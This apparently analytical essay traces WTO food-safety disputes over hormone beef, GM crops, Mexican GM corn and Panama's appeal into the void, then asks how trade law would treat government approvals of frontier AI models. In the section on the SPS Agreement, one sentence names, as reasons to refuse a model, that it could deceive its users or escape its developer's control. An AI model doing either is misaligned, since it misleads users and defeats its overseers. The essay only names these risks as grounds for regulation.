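A regulator that refuses a product or approves it for two years has to give reasons, which the applicant and other governments can examine, but a regulator that only asks for another study does not have to give any. The same problem would arise if a government left an application for a frontier AI model pending until someone invented better safety tests.

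The panel allowed that a general moratorium on final approvals might be justified while a government assessed new evidence, if that evidence contradicted what scientists had believed and bore directly on every product awaiting approval. Europe had not pointed to any such evidence.

To find a breach, the panel needed only one application that the moratorium had unduly delayed, and it found one. It then examined the 27 individual applications and found undue delay in 24. A long delay was not enough by itself. An application for a GM potato had been pending for more than seven years, but the panel held that the complainants had not sufficiently established that the delay was undue.

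In 2015 a WTO panel applied the same rule against the United States, one of the governments that had won the case. It found that American regulators had unduly delayed deciding whether to admit beef from Argentina.

### The national bans

The panel classified the nine national bans as SPS measures, and both sides agreed. The bans therefore needed a risk assessment unless they qualified as provisional measures under Article 5.7. The panel treated that article as a right in itself, not as an exception to the other rules. According to Oliva and Zarrilli, the complainants therefore had to prove that the bans did not meet the article's conditions.

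Europe argued that evidence sufficient for one government can be insufficient for another, because a legislator who wants a high level of protection may need a more precise assessment than the one available. The panel agreed that evidence has to be sufficient for some purpose, but held that the only relevant purpose was carrying out a risk assessment that met the treaty's definition. The European scientific committees had already carried out such assessments for every banned crop, and these still met the definition even if a member state wanted more precision. The evidence was therefore sufficient, and Article 5.7 did not apply.

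The bans therefore had to be based on a risk assessment. The six governments had submitted studies and other documents, but the panel accepted none of them as risk assessments. Austria and Germany, for example, had banned a maize that produces its own insecticide, and the material before the panel included studies of lacewings, which do not eat maize but eat other insects that do. Herwig (2008), in *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?*, notes that in one of these studies the prey had not been fed the banned variety. Like the cancer studies in *EC–Hormones*, the research suggested a possible hazard but did not assess the particular risk.

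The only assessments left were those of the European committees, which had reached favourable conclusions about the crops. Europe pointed out that the Appellate Body had allowed governments to rely on a respected minority view, but the panel replied that such a view had to form part of the risk assessment itself. The panel accepted that if an assessment identified uncertainties, a cautious government might use it to support a stricter measure than other governments would adopt. But Europe had not identified any such uncertainties in the committees' work or explained why those uncertainties warranted a ban.

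To defend the national bans, the Commission's lawyers had to cast doubt on the work of Europe's own scientific advisers, which the Commission had relied on when it approved the crops. A country that had never assessed the crops would not have faced this conflict.

Oliva and Zarrilli worried that the *EC–Biotech* ruling might also mean that once one member's risk assessment showed the evidence was sufficient, no other member could restrict the same product provisionally. The Appellate Body largely removed this danger two years later in *US–Continued Suspension*, when it held that an existing assessment does not settle whether the evidence is sufficient. Some of the European bans might have had a better chance under that later ruling, though the governments would still have had to identify the gaps in the evidence and try to fill them.

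### What the panel did not decide

The panel "did not examine whether biotech products in general are safe or not," according to its interim report, although newspapers had presented the case as a trial of GM food. Agence France-Presse quoted the report in a story that GMWatch reposted as *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* (2006). The panel also did not decide whether GM crops are "like" ordinary crops under trade law, or whether states may require approval before a GM crop goes on sale.

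Both sides could therefore welcome parts of the outcome. Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* praised it on behalf of farmers who grow GM crops. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written by a group critical of the industry, concluded from the interim report that countries could still pass strict laws on GM crops and reject applications, and that Europe had merely failed to apply its own rules properly. That describes the findings on delay fairly but understates the findings on the national bans, which limit the grounds on which a country can refuse a GM crop.

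### The Cartagena Protocol

Europe had hoped for support from the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty concluded in 2000 that regulates trade in living GM organisms. The protocol allows an importing country to take decisions to avoid or minimize possible harm from these organisms even when that harm is scientifically uncertain. Europe asked the panel to consider the protocol when interpreting terms such as "risk assessment" and "undue delay", but did not claim that it overrode the SPS Agreement.

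The panel had to decide whether to consider the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety when interpreting WTO law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to take into account other relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". In *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), the panel decided that "the parties" meant all parties to the treaty being interpreted, in this case every WTO member. Under that reading, it had no duty to consider the protocol, because Argentina and Canada had signed it without ratifying it and the United States had not signed it.

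The panel relied first on the Vienna Convention's definition of a party, which is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. It also thought that its reading would help avoid conflicts between rules, and it did not see why a sovereign state would agree to let treaties it had rejected change the meaning of treaties it had accepted. It left open what should happen if all the governments in a dispute, though not all WTO members, had joined the other treaty. It also said that a panel may consult other treaties as it would a dictionary, to find the ordinary meaning of a word, but after considering the provisions Europe cited, it did not find it "necessary or appropriate" to rely on them. It followed the Appellate Body in declining to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law.

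Oliva and Zarrilli point out that this excludes almost all treaties, because at least one WTO member has not joined them. The protocol had 135 ratifications by early 2007 and still did not count. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa had based strict GM laws on the protocol, which a WTO panel might now give very little weight. An AI safety treaty would have the same weakness in a trade dispute if a few WTO members stayed out of it.

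The argument from consent is also weaker than it looks. A panel can take a treaty into account without applying it, and the SPS Agreement gives legal weight to Codex standards that a member may have opposed. The panel complained that Europe had not explained why the protocol's provisions were relevant, but Europe had made the connection in its submissions. Europe noted, for example, that the protocol normally allows 270 days for a decision and lets the importing country extend this period if it needs more information.

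Considering the protocol would probably not have changed the result. Its normal limit of 270 days does not help a government that approved nothing for almost five years. Its provisions on uncertainty would have been more useful for the national bans, but it too requires a scientifically sound risk assessment. The panel could have explained this in a few paragraphs and done less damage to its standing with environmental lawyers.

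### Does the ruling suit new technologies?

Herwig objects that the panel understood risk in a "deterministic" way, which left little room for precaution or for anything other than science. A risk assessment works well for a familiar hazard, whose frequency and effects scientists can estimate from experience. Herwig distinguishes this from two kinds of ignorance. Scientists may know that a substance causes cancer but not how the danger varies with the dose, or they may know that it is harmful but not whether a given exposure will make people ill or kill them. Such ignorance is normal with a new technology, because scientists have little background knowledge to draw on.

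Herwig also thinks the panel's approach makes regulators less accountable, probably because they can present a choice made under uncertainty as the only conclusion the science allows, so nobody has to defend it politically. Herwig wants tribunals to treat scientific knowledge as contested and regulation as a political decision, while still guarding against protectionism, but acknowledges that this would make the outcomes of legal disputes less certain.

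The panel's defenders have a good answer on the facts of the case. The ruling did not require exact probabilities, and the panel accepted that uncertainty could support a stricter measure if a government identified it and explained why it mattered. The six governments had not done this. Their reasons had also gone to the European scientific committees, which were not trying to help American exporters. If disagreement among scientists were enough to justify a ban, almost any restriction on GM crops would be lawful, because scientists disagree to some extent about all of these crops.

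Herwig's criticism is stronger as a warning about later cases. Assessors can only look for the kinds of harm they have thought of, with the tests they have. When the panel inferred from the existing assessments that the evidence was sufficient, it assumed that the assessors had asked the right questions. That assumption is reasonable for a food additive used for decades, but much less safe for a product that could fail in ways nobody knows yet. The 2008 ruling helps only once new evidence has appeared.

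The company that develops a GM crop usually knows the most about it and gains from its approval. A national regulator can refuse to approve the crop until the company hands over its data, but a WTO panel cannot compel a company to disclose anything. The time allowed for an approval procedure is therefore more important, because a government has the most power to get answers during that procedure.

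### European approvals since 2003

Europe had started approving GM crops again before the panel ruled. The Commission approved a type of sweet maize in May 2004, and a new European Food Safety Authority took over assessing GM food. Europe did not appeal the panel's report, which took effect in November 2006. Canada and Argentina later settled with Europe, and the United States suspended its request to retaliate.

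The political deadlock continued. Wüger reported in 2006 that ministers still regularly failed to reach a majority for or against a crop, so the Commission had made every approval since 2003. In December 2006, weeks after the panel's report took effect, the Commission asked ministers to make Austria lift its bans on two types of GM maize. According to Oliva and Zarrilli, only the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Sweden supported the proposal.

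Delays also continued. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on an application that the company Pioneer had submitted in 2001 to grow a GM maize. Inf'OGM's *GMO authorisation in the EU* reports that three industry associations complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2014 about some twenty other applications. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that between 2012 and 2014 the Commission had repeatedly missed its legal deadlines for decisions on imports. Genetic Literacy Project's *Does EU's delay in approving GMO imports constitute 'maladministration?'* (2016) quotes her conclusion that these failures "constituted maladministration", which was much the same verdict as the WTO panel's ten years earlier.

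The European Union changed its rules on planting instead of trying to overcome the disagreement. Since 2015 a member state has been able to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without having to claim that the crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out within months. The permitted reasons lie largely outside the SPS Agreement, so a government that relies on them does not need to contradict the European scientists. It would still have to defend its ban under other trade rules if an exporter complained.

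The Commission has continued to approve imports of GM maize and soybeans for food and animal feed, usually after member governments fail to agree, but farmers in Europe grow only one GM maize, mostly in Spain. The debate has since moved to gene editing, which can alter a plant without adding genes from another species. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most GM rules.

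### Mexico's restrictions on GM corn

Corn is the staple food of Mexico, where farmers first domesticated it and still grow dozens of native varieties. In December 2020 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador issued a decree to phase out GM corn. A second decree replaced it in February 2023. The new decree immediately banned GM corn in dough and tortillas and ordered government agencies to gradually eliminate it from other food and from animal feed (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Genetically Engineered Corn*).

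Most corn grown in the United States is genetically modified, and Mexico is the crop's largest export market. In August 2023 the United States took the dispute to a panel under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has its own chapter on food safety and animal and plant health. Six of the seven American claims relied on that chapter, and the other relied on the agreement's general prohibition of import restrictions.

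The USMCA's sanitary and phytosanitary chapter follows the SPS Agreement closely. The central finding of the USMCA panel's report, *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024), is that Mexico had based its restrictions neither on international standards nor on an assessment of the risk "as appropriate to the circumstances", a phrase that also appears in Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement. Mexico had submitted dossiers of studies compiled by its national science council, but the panel did not accept them as a risk assessment. As in Europe, the government's position conflicted with earlier decisions by its own regulators. Mexico's health agency had approved dozens of GM corn varieties as food before López Obrador took office.

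The United States won all seven claims. The panel found, among other things, that Mexico had not based its restrictions on scientific principles, had not given others a proper chance to comment on a risk assessment, and had restricted trade more than its level of protection required.

In addition to its food safety case, Mexico argued that GM corn threatened native varieties, because pollen from GM plants can fertilize them and pass on the altered genes. It also said the restrictions protected the indigenous communities that grow these varieties and whose culture depends on them. The USMCA contains exceptions for conserving natural resources, protecting public morals and meeting legal obligations to indigenous peoples. The panel did not accept that any of these exceptions justified the restrictions, though it recognized that Mexico's concerns were sincere and suggested that Mexico address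 them through a proper risk assessment.

The concern about native corn is serious, but the restrictions were poorly designed to address it. Genes spread when someone plants GM grain, and a ban on GM corn in tortillas does not prevent planting. Imported feed corn, which a farmer could plant, remained legal until the agencies phased it out. A ban on planting would have been more direct, and the United States had not challenged Mexico's limits on planting.

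Critics of the ruling have a better argument about diet. Mexicans eat far more corn than most people, much of it lightly processed, so a safety study that assumes an American diet may underestimate their intake. This is a good reason to doubt foreign assessments, but Mexico could have measured that intake. The critics also point out that the tortilla ban did little harm to American exporters, because Mexico grows most of its own white corn for tortillas and imports mainly yellow corn for animals. American corn exports to Mexico reached $5.6 billion in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. The threat to that trade came from the planned phase-out of GM feed.

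Mexico's economy ministry said it disagreed with the panel and considered the restrictions consistent with public health and indigenous rights. According to the business news site Opportimes, it still promised to respect the ruling, partly because Mexico had won an earlier USMCA case about cars. In February 2025 the government declared that the restrictions no longer had any effect.

A month later Mexico amended its constitution to prohibit the planting of GM corn. The amendment does not ban imports, but it requires the authorities to evaluate any other use of GM corn for threats to biosafety, health and the country's heritage. A future restriction on GM tortillas would therefore have to start with the kind of assessment that the panel had found missing.

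## What happens after a ruling

A government that loses an SPS case must change its measure within the period allowed, but it owes exporters nothing for the sales they have already lost. If it leaves the measure in place, the winning government may raise tariffs on its goods until it complies. The European Union accepted such tariffs for more than a decade rather than lift its ban on hormone-treated beef, and the ban is still in force in 2026.

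### How arbitrators set the amount of retaliation

The winning government proposes how much trade to restrict. If the other side objects, arbitrators, usually the members of the original panel, set the amount. The Dispute Settlement Understanding requires retaliation to be "equivalent" to the benefits the winner loses while the unlawful measure stays in place. In 1999 the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European goods a year, while Europe put the American loss at no more than $53.3 million.

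The arbitrators asked how much beef and edible offal Americans would sell in Europe each year if Europe had lifted the ban on 13 May 1999, its deadline for compliance. From that they subtracted the hormone-free meat that Americans could sell with the ban in place. The WTO report on the arbitration sets out the calculation:

Beef: 11,500 × 0.92 × $5,342 − 0.75 × $31.8 million = $32.7 million

Offal: (65,568 × 0.816 × $1,689 − 0.75 × $2.5 million) × 0.95 = $84.1 million

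Europe's reduced-tariff quota for beef from the United States and Canada was 11,500 tonnes. The arbitrators assumed that exporters would fill the quota, that Americans would supply 92 per cent of it, and that the beef would sell for $5,342 a tonne. They counted only three quarters of recent hormone-free exports because Europe had begun testing every American shipment after finding hormones in meat that was supposed to contain none.

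Offal had no quota, so the arbitrators started from average American exports in 1986–88, before the ban took full effect. They cut that tonnage by 18.4 per cent because Europeans were eating less offal. They then took 5 per cent off the final figure to exclude offal used in pet food, which the ban did not cover. The two results add up to $116.8 million a year.

The arbitrators refused to add $20.1 million for sales that American marketing campaigns might have generated, because the link to the ban was too speculative. Canada's award was also much closer to Europe's figure than to its own. Canada had asked for 75 million Canadian dollars a year and Europe had offered at most 3.5 million, according to the WTO report on that arbitration. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* lists the authorized amount as 11.3 million.

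Arbitrators set only the total limit. The United States could choose which goods to tax within that limit, from its list of goods worth $918 million a year.

### No compensation for the past

The ban had blocked American beef since 1989, but the arbitrators counted losses only from the 1999 deadline. They pointed out that the SPS Agreement did not exist before 1995. If exporters had lost $116.8 million a year after the agreement took effect, their losses by the deadline would have been about $510 million, and they could not recover that money under WTO law.

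The arbitrators also agreed with an earlier decision, in a dispute over bananas, that retaliation should induce a government to comply but may not punish it. As IELP Blog's *Cool Arbitrator Finds That Only Lost Trade Is “Recoverable”* (2015) puts it, the WTO "never awards cash". It discusses a dispute over American labels showing where meat came from. Canada and Mexico wanted to retaliate for wider economic harm as well as lost exports, but the arbitrator allowed retaliation only for the lost exports.

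A defending government therefore gains from delay, because it pays no compensation for trade lost during the years of litigation. It gains most when the product has a short commercial life. If a state unlawfully kept out a frontier AI model, the model would probably be obsolete before any retaliation began.

### How the hormone dispute ended

In July 1999 the United States imposed 100 per cent duties on European goods such as Roquefort cheese, truffles, goose pâté and Dijon mustard. The Congressional Research Service reports that the list spared British products because the United Kingdom had indicated support for lifting the ban. Annual American imports of the listed goods fell from about $130 million in 1997–98 to under $15 million in 2008.

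The American retaliation hurt some producers but cost Europe as a whole little. It covered $116.8 million of trade a year, or about 31 cents for each of the European Union's roughly 375 million inhabitants, and the real loss was smaller because producers could sell some of the goods elsewhere. The tariffs did not help American ranchers, and American shoppers paid more for imported food. Gilda Industries, an American importer of Spanish toasted bread, sued the US government over the duties, and a 2010 court decision opened the way to refunds for some importers.

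Europe tried to satisfy the ruling with new scientific assessments and the revised ban of 2003. In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed later research and saw no reason to revise the earlier assessments. It found convincing evidence linking red meat to some hormone-dependent cancers, but said it was "currently unknown" whether hormone residues contributed. The United States replied that Europe still had no proper risk assessment. The Appellate Body's 2008 ruling did not settle the matter, so the ban and the tariffs continued.

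In January 2009 the outgoing Bush administration announced a revised list of goods subject to duties, including a 300 per cent duty on Roquefort. The Obama administration postponed it to allow negotiations, and the two sides signed a memorandum on 13 May 2009, exactly ten years after Europe's deadline. Europe opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes a year for high-quality beef from cattle raised without growth hormones, which was to rise to 45,000 tonnes. The United States dropped the revised list and agreed to phase out its existing duties, which it ended in May 2011, earlier than planned. According to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, the memorandum also suspended the litigation over whether the revised ban complied with the ruling. Canada reached a similar settlement in 2011.

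The settlement rewarded American ranchers who followed the European rule. To use the quota, they had to join a government programme that verifies every stage of production from birth to slaughter and includes laboratory tests of tissue samples for hormones. According to European import data, American beef sales were $5 million to $6 million a year in 2000–2006 and nearly $260 million in 2015. The 2015 figure is more than twice the annual loss the arbitrators had calculated. The approval of larger American plants probably explains part of the growth.

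American ranchers still complained, because the quota was open to other countries, and Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled most of it. In December 2016 the United States took steps to bring back its tariffs. A 2019 agreement resolved this by reserving a growing share of the 45,000-tonne quota for American beef, up to 35,000 tonnes after seven years.

American exporters have fallen far short of filling that share. Irish Farmers Journal's *US beef exports down 12% in 2025* puts their beef shipments to the European Union that year at 11,340 tonnes. Most American beef still comes from cattle treated with hormones, so neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom will accept it.

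### How the biotech claims ended

After losing *EC–Biotech* to three governments, Europe originally had until November 2007 to comply. Two of them, Canada and Argentina, repeatedly agreed to extend the deadline and then settled, Canada in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) describes the result as a dialogue with each country about market access for GM products. The European Commission's press release of 15 July 2009 (IP/09/1142) cited 21 approvals since the panel began as evidence that Europe's procedures were "working normally".

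The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008. Europe objected to the amount, which sent the matter to arbitration, but in February the two sides had the arbitration suspended. The United States can ask for it to resume only in circumstances the two sides agreed beforehand, and USTR still lists the dispute as pending. The WTO (2010) reported that Europe had approved 34 GM products by that December, but the United States complained that Europe had approved none since August.

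The EU still has to report on its compliance. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), accompanied the 206th addendum to the EU's status report in February 2026. National governments had failed to agree on six draft GM approvals in two successive committees, so the Commission again had to decide alone.

The table shows how long each dispute took. The ruling is the Appellate Body's report for hormones and the panel's report for biotech.

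| Dispute | Complaint | Ruling | Settlement | Complaint to ruling | Ruling to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones, United States | January 1996 | January 1998 | May 2009 | 2 years | 11 years 4 months |
| Biotech, Canada | May 2003 | September 2006 | July 2009 | 3 years 4 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Biotech, Argentina | May 2003 | September 2006 | March 2010 | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 6 months |
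| Biotech, United States | May 2003 | September 2006 | None | 3 years 4 months | Unsettled after 20 years |

The governments caused some of the delay. The biotech panel had once expected to finish by March 2005, but all sides asked for more time to prepare their arguments, and the panel needed time to find scientific experts.

### Appeals to an empty tribunal

In both disputes the ruling at least took legal effect. A losing government can now prevent that by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case. WTO members appoint its judges by consensus, so any one member can block appointments. The United States blocked them for the 100th time in September 2026, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports.

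By the meeting of 24 November the count had reached 102. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 members supported the proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. The United States repeated that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples. It also rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should operate while members discuss reform.

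Those discussions have made little progress. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported movement on dispute settlement between December 2024 and September 2026. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would solve the problem by ending appeals. Sumana and Van den Bossche write in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025) that the Appellate Body is likely to remain inoperative for years.

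Governments can still appeal, and the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel report until the appeal is over. The appeal never ends because there are no judges to hear it. The report therefore has no legal effect, so the loser faces no deadline to comply and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that such an appeal "into the void" lets a government legally escape a report against it, because WTO remedies cover only future trade and are available only after the whole process ends.

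Panama has done this in an SPS case. In 2019 and 2020 it restricted or prohibited imports from Costa Rica of strawberries, pineapples, bananas, plantains, dairy products and meat. Costa Rica filed its complaint on 11 January 2021, according to USTR's *Measures concerning the importation of certain products from Costa Rica*. Panama argued that its restrictions on the fruit were provisional because the scientific evidence was insufficient. The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024) reports that the panel rejected this argument in December 2024 and found that the measures lacked a scientific basis.

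LatinNews' *In brief* (2025) reported in January that Panama would appeal. In its notice of appeal, Panama acknowledged that the Appellate Body had no members to hear the case and said it would await instructions once members were appointed. Costa Rica spent almost four years winning the ruling but cannot enforce it. DairyNews.today's *Dairy Trade Conflict Between Panama and Costa Rica Awaits WTO Decision* reports that Panama continued to block products from 26 Costa Rican processing plants after the appeal.

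Even governments that condemn such appeals have filed them. The European Union told other members in February 2026 that an appeal in present circumstances amounts to "effectively blocking" a dispute. Three months earlier, it had appealed a panel report on its own duties on Indonesian steel. It said in its defence that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia another way to hear appeals, and that Indonesia had not accepted.

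### The interim appeal arrangement

The European Union had offered Indonesia the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), or a similar procedure for the two of them. Nineteen WTO members announced the MPIA in April 2020. They promised to take appeals in disputes with one another to arbitration, which the Dispute Settlement Understanding already allowed, instead of to the Appellate Body. Arbitrators are chosen at random from a standing pool of ten, and their award binds both sides.

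The MPIA had 62 members covering 60.4 per cent of world trade when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That total counts the European Union and each of its 27 member states separately. China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico are also members, but the United States is not. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists Costa Rica but not Panama, so Costa Rica could not insist on arbitration with Panama.

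The MPIA would leave large gaps if governments brought the main SPS disputes again today. It would fully cover *Australia–Salmon* and *Australia–Apples*, as well as Canada's part of the hormone and biotech disputes. But the United States, a party to five of the eight main disputes, is not a member, and neither is South Korea, the defendant in *Korea–Radionuclides*. A losing government outside the arrangement could do what Panama did.

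### The SPS Committee

Governments take most of their complaints about food, animal and plant health rules to the SPS Committee. A government describes its "specific trade concern", the other government answers, and members with the same complaint can support it. The committee cannot rule on who is right. A government can raise a concern again at later meetings, and many do so for years.

Members raised 71 concerns in November 2025, 76 in March 2026 and 79 in June (Whitworth, 2026, *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting*). In November 2026 they raised 78, of which only five were new. The new ones included Japan's delay in approving beef from Paraguay and Colombia's refusal to recognize Chile as free of avian influenza (WTO, 2026). An older argument over European pesticide limits also continued. The United States and several other countries objected to plans to end special limits for imported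 food (Whitworth, 2026, *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting*).

Members had raised 640 concerns since 1995, not counting the five new ones. They had reported 326 of these (51 per cent) as resolved and another 75 as partially resolved, which together make up 63 per cent. These figures depend on what governments tell the WTO Secretariat. In 2026 the Secretariat asked 39 members about concerns they had not raised since November 2024, and only 25 replied.

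Concerns that members have settled but never reported therefore count as unresolved. A report that a concern is resolved does not show whether the importing government changed its rule or the exporters learned to meet it. The record does show that governments often settle these arguments without a tribunal, at much less cost than a case that takes years.

### Do rulings change risk policy?

The hormone dispute is the best evidence that a state can lose a ruling and still keep its restriction if it accepts the trade consequences. Europe first lost exports to retaliation and then opened its market to hormone-free beef, but it never accepted the additional risk from hormone-treated beef. The arbitrators called retaliation a temporary last resort and compliance the preferred outcome, so neither the lost exports nor the market access made the ban lawful, but nothing in the system forced Europe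 to comply.

The biotech ruling had a more mixed effect. Europe had resumed approvals before the panel ruled, perhaps partly because of the complaint, but it later let member states refuse to allow GM crops to be planted without justifying the refusal scientifically.

Rulings on plant quarantine have changed policy more directly. Japan eased its conditions on American apples in 2005, after a second panel ruled against it, and Australia began admitting New Zealand apples in 2011. Farmers in both countries had reasons to resist, but the rules addressed narrow technical questions that few voters cared about. Europe's ban, by contrast, had broad public support, and Europe lost little by keeping it.

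The consequences of ignoring a ruling also depend on who wins the case. In December 2024, the month a WTO panel ruled against Panama, a panel under the North American trade agreement ruled against Mexico's restrictions on GM corn. Mexico withdrew them within two months. It had no appeal with which to delay the result, and the complainant was the United States, which buys most of Mexico's exports. Panama could block its ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Even if the ruling had taken effect, Costa Rica, the complainant, could have hurt Panama with tariffs far less than the United States could have hurt Mexico. Both the lack of an appeal and American economic power would make a ruling harder to ignore, but these two cases don't show how much each mattered.

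The rules probably have more influence than the main disputes suggest, because governments that care little about a restriction tend to drop it before a panel rules. Some of the 326 concerns that members report as resolved may have ended this way. If so, the Appellate Body's paralysis should also weaken the committee, because an importing government has less reason to compromise when it can escape a ruling. The increase from 71 concerns to 78 in a year is consistent with this but too small to establish it.

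## What existing law says about AI approvals that are too strict or too lax

No treaty in force sets conditions for approving a frontier AI model, so governments that disagreed about an approval would have to rely on law written for other purposes.

If a developer's home state complains that another government has refused a safe model, trade law offers several ways to bring the complaint, though none requires as much evidence from the refusing state as the SPS Agreement does. Trade law has no rule against approving a model that endangers people in other countries, so a government complaining about such an approval would have to rely on general international law about cross-border harm.

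### Why the SPS Agreement does not cover AI models

Annex A(1) of the SPS Agreement contains a closed list of four purposes, all of which concern pests, diseases or unsafe food. A state might refuse an AI model because it could help criminals break into banks, deceive its users or escape its developer's control, but none of these reasons is on the list.

The *EC–Biotech* panel read the list of risks in Annex A(1) broadly enough to cover most worries about GM crops, but an AI model is not an organism or a substance in food. The agreement is most likely to cover a refusal to approve a model because it could help someone engineer a disease of crops or livestock. Such a refusal would arguably protect plants or animals from the spread of disease, and the panel accepted fairly indirect links between a product and such harm. But the refusal would probably fall outside the agreement if the feared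 virus passed only between people, because Annex A(1) covers human diseases only when animals, plants or their products carry them. The duty to assess risks would then depend on whether the virus infects crops or people, which makes little sense.

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) discusses AI as a tool for inspectors under the SPS Agreement, and suggests that it could detect pests earlier and improve risk assessments. The agreement does not apply to an AI system just because inspectors use it to check fruit.

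### AI inside a product

In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a discussion paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO, Benifei (2026) points out that AI affects trade through goods that contain it, digitally delivered services and data flows. The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services, so which rules apply depends largely on how a model reaches its users.

If the AI is part of a product, such as a car or a surgical robot, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) applies. It covers technical regulations and the procedures for checking that products comply with them. In disputes over asbestos and sardines, the Appellate Body held that a rule is a technical regulation only if it is mandatory and sets out characteristics for an identifiable group of products.

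The European Union's AI Act of 2024 fits this definition in part. Sekine explains in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification under other EU laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. The act also treats some systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in education, employment or border control. Rules for a lift's safety software plainly concern goods, but rules for software that ranks job applicants over the internet look more like rules about a service.

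Rules about training are harder to classify. A state might require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, even if the training happens abroad. The TBT Agreement covers production methods only if they relate to the product's characteristics, and in a 2014 dispute over seal products the Appellate Body looked for a "sufficient nexus" between the two. Removing instructions for making weapons should change what the finished model can do, so that rule would probably qualify, but a rule about copyright in the training data might not. In 2024 a panel in a dispute over Malaysian palm oil read "characteristics" broadly and accepted that a fuel's status as renewable can be one. A panel might therefore also accept an AI system's official risk category as a characteristic.

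Where the TBT Agreement applies, its central rule is Article 2.2, which says that a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The article's non-exhaustive list of objectives includes national security, human health and safety, and preventing deceptive practices. Governments are to consider the available scientific and technical information, among other things, when they assess the risks.

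The TBT Agreement has no equivalent of the SPS duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. Europe lost the SPS dispute over the hormone MGA simply because it had no assessment. A complainant under the TBT Agreement would normally have to show that a milder measure was reasonably available and would protect the importing state equally well. A government that refused an AI model on weak evidence could therefore win if the complainant could not identify such a measure.

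Evidence would still matter, because a government that could not explain how its refusal made anyone safer would struggle to show that the refusal served its objective. But the lack of an assessment would only weaken its defence. The TBT Agreement is closer to SPS law on delay, since Article 5.2 requires members to complete their procedures for checking products "as expeditiously as possible".

### Whose standards count

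The TBT Agreement also requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the objectives the agreement expressly names.

Unlike the SPS Agreement, the TBT Agreement does not name the bodies whose standards count. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, notes that this lets governments choose whichever body suits them. The main candidate for AI is a joint committee of two private standards organizations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. By August 2024 it had published 31 standards and was preparing 36 more. One of the published standards, ISO/IEC 42001, describes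 how an organization should manage its AI systems. A company can follow it and still build a dangerous model, so an importing state could reasonably call it ineffective for judging a particular model.

Australia defended its plain packaging for cigarettes by citing guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. A WTO panel found that the guidelines were not a standard because they did not set product requirements "for common and repeated use", so Australia could not rely on the presumption. Azevedo adds that a relevant standards body must be open to all WTO members. A testing protocol that a few governments with AI safety institutes agreed among themselves would probably fail that condition, even if it was the best one available.

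### AI supplied over the internet

An AI model that runs on a foreign company's servers, such as a chatbot opened in a browser, most naturally counts as a service rather than an imported product in the usual sense. It then falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), although WTO members have never agreed how the existing agreements apply to digital products.

GATS has fewer duties that apply to every member than the agreements on goods do. One is to treat suppliers from all member states equally, apart from listed exemptions. A government could not approve a French model and refuse a similar American one merely because of its origin. But most of what GATS requires depends on the commitments each member chooses to make for particular services. According to the WTO, only 20 per cent of members have made full commitments in services that use AI intensively, and another 23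 per cent have made partial ones. Almost 80 per cent of low-income members have made none.

Commitments are more common for computer services, the category that fits AI models best. Of the 141 national schedules (the European Union counts as one), 84 include some commitment on computer services, but only 53 cover the whole sector. A state without a relevant commitment may generally exclude foreign AI services if it treats all foreign suppliers alike.

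The leading case for a state with a full commitment is Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to American laws on internet gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body held that a complete ban on supplying gambling remotely amounted to a quota of zero, which broke the United States' commitment to open its market. A ban on all foreign AI models would look much the same. Refusing one model because it failed a safety test would be closer to a rule about quality, which GATS allows more freely. Members must administer such rules reasonably and impartially. If they require authorization for a service they have committed to open, they must tell the applicant their decision within a reasonable period.

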